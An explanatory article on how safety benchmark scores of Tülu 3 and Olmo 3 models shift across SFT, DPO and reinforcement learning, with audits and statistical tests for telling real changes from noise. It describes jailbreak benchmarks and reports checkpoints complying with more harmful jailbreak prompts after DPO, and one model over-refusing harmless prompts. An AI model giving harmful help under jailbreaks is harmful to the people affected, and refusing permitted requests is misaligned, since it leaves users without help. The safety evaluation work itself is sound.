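# How safety benchmark scores change through preference optimisation and later post-training, and how losses are recovered

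## Post-training stages and safety scores

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers work in stages, each with its own data and training signal, and after each stage they save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. Safety benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts, most of them harmful requests, that developers run on a checkpoint to see how it responds. The scores often change between checkpoints. In some published models they drop during preference optimisation, the middle stage, and in others they rise throughout post-training.

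Much of the public evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its intermediate checkpoints, data and code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers a family of models that the institute trained from scratch.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

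Olmo 3 7B Instruct went through the full sequence. The "7B" means it has seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, given the text so far. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other documents, and adjusted the weights to make the token that came next in the text more likely. Ettinger and colleagues then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and factual questions, and on 50 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle.

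Pretraining produces a base model, which tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the largest Llama 3.1 base model, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

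**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** comes next. The training signal is the same as in pretraining, but the data are prompts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Olmo 3 7B Instruct used about 2.15 million examples, of which roughly 110,000, or 5%, came from three safety datasets. Two of these, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, combine harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some disguised. CoCoNot adds requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or beyond its abilities, together with similar requests that it should answer. Much of a model's refusal behaviour starts at this stage. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety datasets out of SFT for their 8B model, its safety average was 74.7 instead of 93.1, while most other skills stayed about the same.

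Olmo 3 7B Instruct had in effect two rounds of SFT, because its SFT run started from the SFT checkpoint of a sister model, Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developers found that starting from that checkpoint improved the Instruct model's results.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The model was trained on about 260,000 of these. For many of them, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, without judging either. For others, they collected four answers from different models, had GPT-4.1 grade them, and kept the best and the worst. About a tenth of the prompts came from the three safety datasets. For these prompts, choosing by model size does not guarantee that the chosen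 answer is the refusal. Grading did not guarantee this in Tülu 3 either, because GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness.

In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, the model writes its own answers instead of training on example answers, and an automatic check scores them. For mathematics, the check compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases, and for instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it tests each constraint. Olmo 3 also includes general chat, which has no such check, so another language model grades quality between 0 and 1. The pool for the Instruct model held about 172,000 prompts in these four domains. Safety is not one of them, though some chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 SFT collection, which contains safety examples.

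According to Lambert, SFT teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference training mostly shapes style, and RLVR improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. None of these stages is dedicated to safety. Safety examples make up part of the SFT and DPO data, and the other training in those stages, or the RLVR that follows, may weaken the behaviour they teach.

Developers also choose which checkpoint to publish from several candidates. Ettinger and colleagues tried different learning rates and amounts of preference data, then ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates. One had the best benchmark average, and the other scored slightly lower but did better when the developers tried it by hand.

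### The DPO loss

The loss is built from one measure, the change in an answer's log-probability since DPO began:

$$
\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

The loss on a single preference pair compares this change for the two answers, and training minimises the average over all pairs:

$$
\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_r)\bigr)
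$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one; $y$ stands for either answer.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model.
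- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.
- $\beta$ is a positive coefficient that the developer sets.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO, normally the SFT checkpoint. The quantity $\Delta_\theta(y)$ therefore measures how far training has moved the probability of one answer from its starting point. Since the reference never changes, Lambert and colleagues computed its probabilities once and stored them, so they didn't need to keep a second model in memory.

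At the first step the two models are identical, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a chosen answer and halves that of the rejected answer. The difference between the two values of $\Delta_\theta$ is now about 1.39, and the loss on that pair has fallen to 0.63 if $\beta = 0.1$, or to 0.22 if $\beta = 1$. With a smaller $\beta$, the model must therefore move further from the reference to reach the same loss.

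The coefficient comes from an older objective, which maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, a measure of how far its distribution over answers has moved. DPO optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

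Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both used a length-normalised variant of DPO, which divides the $\beta$ applied to each answer by the number of tokens in that answer. Human and model judges tend to favour long answers, and the division is meant to weaken that bias. On an early Tülu 3 checkpoint, the best length-normalised run averaged 57.3 across all skills, compared with 55.7 before DPO and 55.2 after a run with the ordinary loss. Values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between the two versions. Both projects set $\beta$ to 5, which for a 50-token answer becomes 0.1, the value used in the ordinary run.

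### Group relative policy optimisation

The usual reinforcement learning method for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in Olmo 3. Each answer is scored, and its advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If three of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The update makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, and clipping limits the effect of any one batch. When all eight answers get the same score, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread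 of rewards in the group and adds a KL penalty. Olmo 3 removed both, so its objective has no term that keeps the model close to its starting checkpoint. Tülu 3 kept a KL penalty.

### From a prompt to a percentage

To compute a safety score, evaluators have the checkpoint respond to each benchmark prompt. For Tülu 3 they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, while for Olmo 3 they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes responses vary between runs, and reported the mean of three runs. They remove any reasoning the model writes out, and a judge then labels the response. In both projects, the judge for all six development benchmarks is WildGuard (Han et al., 2024), a classifier that separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The score is the percentage of responses with the desired label.

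These labels give three rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge marks as giving harmful help. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can neither refuse nor help, for example by answering a request for a phishing email with a vague paragraph on what phishing is. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, often because they resemble harmful ones.

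Both projects average the same six benchmarks. The table gives the Olmo 3 versions.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | No | No | Safe response |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | Yes | No | Refusal |
| XSTest | 450 | No | Yes, 250 | Refusal if harmful, an answer if harmless |
| WildGuardTest | 749 | Yes | No penalty for refusing them | Safe response |
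| WildJailbreak | 2,250 | Yes | Yes, 250 | Refusal if harmful, an answer if harmless |
| TrustLLM JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Yes | No | Refusal |

HarmBench consists of openly harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation, plus requests for copyrighted text. Do-Anything-Now puts requests adapted from HarmBench inside a well-known family of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. JailbreakTrigger uses 13 attack methods, and its prompts are split evenly between questions about bad behaviour and instructions to produce toxic text. WildGuardTest draws on synthetic attacks and real conversations between users and chatbots.

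XSTest and WildJailbreak test for over-refusal. The harmless prompts in XSTest use words typical of dangerous requests, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. Those in WildJailbreak have the elaborate form of a jailbreak. The Olmo 3 tables list separate WildJailbreak scores for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the average uses the mean of the two.

Higher is better for every figure in the average. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts on which the model complies, so lower is better. On HarmBench and WildGuardTest, Lambert and colleagues measured refusals, while Ettinger and colleagues measured whether the response was safe, so the two projects' scores are not directly comparable.

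### Why refusing everything is not enough

The simplest way to stop a model from giving harmful help is to make it refuse every request, but such a model is useless and can itself cause harm, for example by not telling someone how to dispose of old medicines safely. The six-benchmark average penalises blanket refusal only mildly. A program that returned the same refusal to every prompt would score 100 on four of the benchmarks, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44 on XSTest, averaging about 82. Gemma 3 27B, a working assistant from Google, averages 68.8 in the Olmo 3 evaluation.

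K2-V2 Instruct, a 70B model from the open research group LLM360, refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its six scores still average 88.5 by the Olmo 3 formula, higher than the 83.6 of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which answered 92.3% of the same harmless prompts. K2-V2 answered far more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, where its score of 87.9 is possible only if it answered at least three-quarters of them. It seems to reject prompts written in the form of a jailbreak, even when the request itself is harmless.

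## How safety scores moved in published models

The Allen Institute has published safety averages for several of its models after each post-training stage. In the six models in the table below, the average fell during DPO in three and rose in three. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in three and raised it in three, and all four combinations of rises and falls across the two stages occur.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Final | Change in DPO | Change in RLVR |
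|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −5.4 | −0.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | +0.5 | +3.5 |

"Final" means the released model, after RLVR. The Tülu 3 levels are not comparable with the Olmo 3 levels, because the two projects scored some benchmarks differently.

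Ettinger and colleagues also list the scores on each benchmark, and averaging these gives the published Olmo 3 averages to within 0.1 point. For the DPO checkpoints, the calculated average is 89.0 rather than the published 88.9 for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, and 90.0 rather than 89.9 for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Rounding in the individual scores is enough to explain these differences. For the 32B Instruct model, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives the same three averages as the paper in *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, the web page published with the weights.

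Some of the changes are small enough to be noise, even though each Olmo 3 score is based on three runs. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores on 14 other benchmarks vary between runs of the same model and found standard deviations from about 0.2 to 1.5 points, but they gave no such figure for safety. It is therefore hard to tell whether safety improved when DPO added 0.4 points to 7B Instruct's score and 0.5 to 32B Think's, or when Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct regained 0.6 points in reinforcement learning.

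### Tülu 3

Tülu 3, released in November 2024, is the oldest of these models and has the largest losses. Both sizes lost points in DPO and a few more in RLVR, and neither recovered any of them. The 8B model lost 7.6 points in total, 5.9 of them in DPO, and the 70B model lost 6.1, 5.4 of them in DPO.

The 8B model's score fell most on the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. The 18.6-point drop during DPO lowered the six-benchmark average by 3.1 points, about half of the total decline at that stage. The other five benchmarks fell by about 3.4 points each on average. During RLVR, Do-Anything-Now fell another 7.7 points and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the decline in the average, while the other five fell by only about half a point each.

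Including safety data in SFT raised the 8B model's score from 74.7 to 93.1. The two later stages reversed about two-fifths of that gain, leaving the final model well above 74.7.

### Olmo 3 Instruct

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is the only one of the six models whose average fell in DPO and then partly recovered, regaining less than a fifth of the loss. Its average also combines two changes, fewer refusals on jailbreaks and more answers to harmless prompts.

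Safety fell between SFT and DPO, but 18 of the 20 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for this model rose. The only other score to fall was IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, which dropped by 0.4. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.4 to 86.6, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers, rose from 42.2 to 69.7. A developer who judged the DPO stage by its overall average would have had good reason to keep it despite the drop in safety.

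The smaller Instruct model's average score moved in the opposite direction, rising slightly in DPO and falling in reinforcement learning. The average barely changed in DPO because large changes on individual benchmarks cancelled out. The HarmBench score rose by 6.6 points, while the Do-Anything-Now score fell by 7.1. On WildJailbreak, the model refused fewer of the harmful prompts (72.5%, down from 80.9%) and answered more of the harmless ones (96.4%, up from 88.1%), so the combined score was almost unchanged. By this measure, DPO made the model more willing to answer prompts that look like jailbreaks, whether or not the underlying request was harmful.

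Gains offset less of the losses during reinforcement learning. Do-Anything-Now fell from 82.9 to 75.2, a 7.7-point drop that happens to match Tülu 3 8B's at this stage, and JailbreakTrigger fell from 85.2 to 79.2. These two benchmarks account for almost all of the 2.3-point drop in the average. Scores on HarmBench and XSTest, which contain no jailbreaks, barely changed.

The Do-Anything-Now score fell at both stages in Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct, although the two models' average safety scores changed in different ways.

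### Olmo 3 Think

The two Think models started much lower but improved at both stages. 7B Think finished at 70.7, still 17 points below 7B Instruct. Longer reinforcement learning later raised the 32B model's score to 83.6 in version 3.1.

The low averages come mainly from jailbreak prompts. After SFT, 7B Think refused only 19.3% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts and 23.4% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. On XSTest, which uses plain prompts, it scored 91.6, slightly higher than 7B Instruct at the same stage. It also answered 99.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so it seems to have answered most prompts written in that style, harmful or not. Because it refused few jailbreaks after SFT, it had few such refusals to lose in later training, which may be one reason its scores did not fall.

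The amount of safety data does not explain the difference, since safety examples made up about 4% of the Think SFT data and 5% of the Instruct SFT data, and came from the same three datasets. But Ettinger and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write the reasoning and answers for the safety prompts in the Think data. A 32B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs averages 63.6 in the same evaluation, close to the 64.8 of 32B Think after SFT. The Think models may have learned R1's way of handling safety prompts along with its reasoning, though Ettinger and colleagues did not test this by changing the source of the answers.

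Olmo 3 7B Instruct started from the SFT checkpoint of 7B Think, and another round of SFT raised its average safety score from 65.8 to 89.5 and its Do-Anything-Now score from 19.3 to 90.0. That is a far larger change than any in the table above. The new data contained no written reasoning, so the training examples and the model's way of answering both changed, and the effects of the two can't be separated using these scores.

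DPO also used a much lower learning rate for the Think models. The rate, which scales each update to the weights, was 8 × 10⁻⁸ for 7B Think and 7 × 10⁻⁸ for 32B Think, less than a tenth of the 1 × 10⁻⁶ used for 7B Instruct. Smaller updates and fewer preference pairs should change behaviour less, and the averages moved by only 1.9 and 0.5 points.

### An independent audit of the 7B checkpoints

All the scores so far come from the developers' own benchmarks. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) at the Cognizant AI Lab tested the public checkpoints from every post-training stage of Olmo 3 7B on two other benchmarks. They mainly wanted to find out whether training for reasoning makes models less safe and how to repair the damage.

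SORRY-Bench contains 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, but a loading error dropped four, so the test used 436. The public set of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 1,200 requests covering violent crime, weapons, child sexual exploitation, defamation, privacy, copyright and specialised advice. For this comparison, Latif and colleagues used the original wording of the requests, without added jailbreaks. Each checkpoint produced one response per request with greedy decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then labelled the final answer as safe or unsafe.

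The table lists these rates alongside some of the developers' scores for the same checkpoints. StrongReject is another set of jailbreaks, which Ettinger and colleagues excluded from the safety average and did not use during development.

| Measure | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct final | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher is better* | | | | | | |
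| Six-benchmark average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| HarmBench | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| StrongReject | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| *Lower is better* | | | | | | |
| SORRY-Bench unsafe rate | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| AILuminate unsafe rate | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% |

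DPO raised the unsafe rate in both the Think and Instruct branches on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in both branches on SORRY-Bench, but on AILuminate it lowered the Think rate and slightly raised the Instruct rate. Both final models had higher unsafe rates than Instruct SFT, the safest checkpoint that Latif and colleagues tested in this family.

The AILuminate results are more certain than the SORRY-Bench results because they come from nearly three times as many requests. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct rates of 3.0% and 5.3% correspond to 13 and 23 unsafe answers out of 436. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these counts, about 2–5% and 4–8%, overlap. On AILuminate, the intervals are about 4–6% before DPO and 7–11% after it, and they do not overlap. The Think branch's intervals also overlap on SORRY-Bench but not on AILuminate.

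Latif and colleagues happened to run the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same greedy settings, and its score rose from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 4.8% to 5.4% on AILuminate. Only 63% and 55% of the responses were identical, although greedy decoding is meant to give the same output every time. The second SORRY-Bench score equals the final Instruct model's, so the evidence that this model never returned to its SFT level is weak on that benchmark. The claim is well supported on AILuminate, where the model's 9.8% is far above both runs. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct model's score fell 1.4 points on one benchmark and rose 0.9 on the other, changes not much larger than the difference between the two runs.

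SORRY-Bench's own judge, a version of Mistral 7B that checks whether a response fulfils the request, also supports the finding about DPO. It marked more responses as fulfilling the request than Claude did at every stage. DPO raised the Instruct rate from 14.2% after SFT to 24.9%, and the Think rate from 34.9% to 46.3%. Reinforcement learning then brought the Think rate back down to 34.6%, but the Instruct rate fell only to 24.1%.

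The final Olmo 3 Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Latif and colleagues point out that the two branches differ in data and objectives, so this comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the gap. They ran a more controlled test on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Switching reasoning on, with the weights unchanged, raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase, in the 8B model, could be due to chance. Some of the gap between the Olmo 3 models may therefore come from the reasoning itself.

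The audit also included the base model and five experimental models called RL-Zero, which the institute trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The base model had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench. The rate was 10.3% for the RL-Zero model trained on precise instructions, 25.7% for the one trained on code, 35.1% for the one trained on mathematics, and 55.7% for the one trained on general chat. Reinforcement learning can greatly raise or lower the unsafe rate, depending on what it rewards, even when the training is for other skills.

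### Opposite results from the same checkpoints

After DPO, the 7B Instruct and 7B Think models looked slightly safer by the developers' six-benchmark average but less safe in the AILuminate audit, where the Instruct model's unsafe answers nearly doubled. A team that ran only the six-benchmark suite could conclude that DPO had done no harm.

Averaging explains part of the conflict between the developers' results and the audit for the Instruct model. Several of the developers' tests moved in the same direction as the audit. The model refused fewer Do-Anything-Now prompts and fewer harmful WildJailbreak prompts, and its StrongReject score fell by 4.3 points. These losses were not visible in the developers' average because it also includes HarmBench, which improved, and the harmless half of WildJailbreak. The audit had no harmless requests, so the model's refusing fewer of them could not improve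 its audit result.

The rise in the HarmBench score during DPO still needs explaining, because results on the two audit benchmarks got worse. All three benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, and on all three the judge checked for harmful help, not just for the absence of a refusal. The results conflict more in the Think branch, where the StrongReject score also rose a little and only the audit showed a decline.

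Sampling is unlikely to be the reason. Ettinger and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding for the audit. But when Latif and colleagues varied the temperature on the Instruct SFT checkpoint, its unsafe rates at temperatures up to 1.0 stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2% and 6.4% on AILuminate. At least on AILuminate, that variation is smaller than the changes during DPO, though the test covered only one checkpoint.

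The difference could still come from the judges or the requests. The developers used WildGuard as the judge, and the audit used Claude Haiku 4.5. Two quite different judges both showed an increase on SORRY-Bench, so the choice of requests seems the more likely explanation. The benchmarks cover different harms. For example, HarmBench has a section on copyrighted text, while AILuminate includes specialised advice and defamation. DPO could have made the model's responses safer on some subjects and less safe on others. However, Latif and colleagues did not run WildGuard on their responses, so the judge may still account for some of the difference.

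The measures are more consistent for reinforcement learning in the Think branch. Between the DPO checkpoint and the final model, the average, HarmBench, Do-Anything-Now and StrongReject all rose, and both unsafe rates fell. The results are still mixed for the Instruct branch. The average, Do-Anything-Now and StrongReject fell, HarmBench hardly changed, and the audit benchmarks moved slightly in opposite directions.

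### Other open recipes

The large effect of SFT also appears outside the Allen Institute's models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, compares training stages across several model families, including Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The base models hardly ever refused and often produced toxic text, while the instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. In Olmo 3 7B, too, the biggest difference in the audit was between the base model, which had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench, and the checkpoints after SFT, which had rates of 3.0% and 8.9%.

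The effect of preference training is less consistent. OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, followed the same three stages as Tülu 3 and used its safety benchmarks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares DPO learning rates, but the average in that comparison leaves out safety. Ettinger and colleagues compared mixtures of DPO prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct on nine benchmarks, none of which measured safety. Developers who choose a setting from such a comparison may not notice any drop in refusals until a later evaluation. In the Olmo 3 safety evaluation, the finished OLMo 2 models average 91.1 at 7B and 84.2 at 32B, and the 7B model scores higher than both finished Olmo 3 Instruct models. These scores cover only the finished models, so they don't show how safety changed during training.

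Safety scores fell in some controlled experiments. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to two versions of a model that differed in their late pretraining data, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. The refusal rate fell by 9.1 points in one version and 6.8 points in the other.

Other papers find that preference training makes a model safer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. One method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a preference term to the SFT loss instead of using a separate stage, so the results compare alternative methods rather than successive checkpoints. With Gemma, StrongReject attacks succeeded about 31% of the time after ordinary SFT, 7.9% after SFT with added reasoning, and 0% after ORPO. But the ORPO model also refused 31.6%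 of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT and 0.8% after SFT with reasoning. Its low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied DPO after SFT to several models and found that it moved them in opposite directions. Results could also differ widely between runs of the same model. Two Llama runs used the same design of preference pairs, but one refused 94.9% of harmful prompts and 29.5% of harmless ones, while the other did worse on both counts, refusing 89.3% of harmful prompts and 74.8% of harmless ones.

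## How to tell whether a change in score is real

When a safety score falls between two checkpoints, the model may have become more willing to give harmful help, or it may have stopped refusing harmless requests. The difference may also come from chance or from a change in how the evaluators ran the test. It makes sense to begin with checks that need only published scores, because the others need new responses or even new training runs.

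### Take the average apart

The average for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during DPO, then rose to 89.5 during reinforcement learning. The table lists the scores from Ettinger and colleagues that make up those averages.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final | Change in DPO | Change in RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 | −8.7 | +0.3 |
| HarmBench | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
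| JailbreakTrigger | 91.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 | −5.3 | −0.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| XSTest | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 | −32.0 | +9.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 | +12.7 | −0.8 |
| WildJailbreak, mean of the two | 85.2 | 75.6 | 79.7 | −9.6 | +4.1 |

The largest change is on the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. The model refused about 1,670 of the 2,000 after SFT, 1,030 after DPO and 1,210 after reinforcement learning. DPO also made it answer more of the harmless prompts, so the combined score fell by only 9.6 points. WildJailbreak is one of six benchmarks in the published average, so it accounts for 1.6 of the 3.2 points that the average lost.

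With only the harmful half of WildJailbreak counted, the six-benchmark average is 91.8 after SFT, 85.0 after DPO and 86.3 at the end. The drop during DPO is then nearly 7 points, more than twice the published drop of 3.2. These averages still include some harmless prompts, because XSTest also mixes harmful and harmless prompts and Ettinger and colleagues give only its combined score.

WildJailbreak also accounts for all of the later recovery. During reinforcement learning, it raised the published average by 0.7 points, while the other five benchmarks together lowered it by 0.1.

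These numbers could mean that DPO undid part of the model's safety training, since the model stopped refusing about 640 harmful prompts. They could also mean that DPO corrected over-refusal, since the model refused about 33 of the 250 harmless prompts after SFT and one after DPO.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a way to compare these readings. It assumes that the model refuses whenever a prompt seems suspicious enough. A change in that threshold is then different from a change in the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the theory measures as

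$$
d' = z(H) - z(F)
$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The value is 2.1 after SFT, 2.7 after DPO and 2.5 for the final model. By this measure, DPO made the model less likely to refuse but no worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. The apparent improvement from SFT to DPO is uncertain, since the value after DPO depends on the refusal of a single harmless prompt.

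A higher threshold for refusing is still a loss of safety if the additional answers are harmful, but the published scores don't clearly show whether they are. The three benchmarks whose scores fell most use jailbreak-style prompts and count refusals. WildGuardTest also uses such prompts but counts safe responses, and its score hardly changed. Some of the prompts that the model no longer refuses may therefore get replies that neither refuse nor help. A developer with the saved responses could check by counting those that WildGuard labels harmful.

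### Compare the change with chance variation

A benchmark is a sample of the requests that a model might receive, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If two checkpoints have the desired response on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}
$$

Do-Anything-Now has 300 prompts. The fall from 93.6 to 84.9 is 8.7 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of 2.5 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 2,000 comparisons. The later rise from 84.9 to 85.2 is a change of one prompt, or a tenth of a standard error, and is no evidence of recovery.

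The harmful half of WildJailbreak has 2,000 prompts, so it can be used to detect smaller changes. The rise from 51.5 to 60.5 during reinforcement learning has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is much larger than this kind of noise would be likely to produce. The table gives each change as a multiple of its standard error.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Change in DPO | Change in RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
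| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | −3.5 | +0.1 |
| HarmBench | 320 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 749 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| XSTest | 450 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 2,000 | −23 | +5.8 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 250 | +5.9 | −1.0 |

A single change in score usually counts as significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. But this table makes 14 comparisons, so one of them could easily exceed that by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which raises the cutoff here to about 2.9 standard errors. The DPO changes on Do-Anything-Now and both halves of WildJailbreak still exceed it, but the one on JailbreakTrigger does not.

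The same method gives a standard error of about 0.75 points for the change in the six-benchmark average. The average falls by about four times that during DPO, but its 0.6-point recovery is smaller than one standard error. The recovery on WildJailbreak is therefore clear only from that benchmark's own score.

These standard errors are approximate. Ettinger and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise a little. But the formula assumes that prompts are independent, and many jailbreak benchmarks reuse the same templates. For example, the 1,212 HarmBench jailbreaks used in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) were built from 300 requests and only 91 templates. A checkpoint that becomes vulnerable to one template can stop refusing a dozen prompts at once, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Resampling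 whole templates instead of single prompts would account for this.

#### Paired tests

Both checkpoints respond to the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The formula also ignores this, treating the two scores as if they came from different prompts. A paired test removes the shared difficulty by using only the prompts whose label changed.

Suppose that, of the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts, 30 went from refusal to compliance during DPO and 4 went from compliance to refusal. The net loss of 26 refusals matches the published fall of 8.7 points. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 34 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 6 in a million. The unpaired calculation gave about 1 in 2,000 for the same fall. Pairing helps here as long as fewer than about 59 prompts changed label, the number expected if the two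 checkpoints' responses were unrelated.

This paired test needs the label for each prompt, which published percentages don't include, so developers have to save the labels. Latif and colleagues saved them when they compared the final Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct models. On SORRY-Bench, the models differed by 3.7 points, with a paired 95% interval of 1.2 to 6.2 points and a McNemar p-value of 0.009. This difference would not have stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction for their six answer comparisons, although the AILuminate difference would have.

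#### Several responses to each prompt

Models can respond differently to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 openly harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds for each prompt. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts produced responses with different labels (refusal, partial help or compliance). With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the share was 13–24% across the five seeds. Even with greedy decoding it was 5–12%, partly because the judge that labelled the responses was inconsistent.

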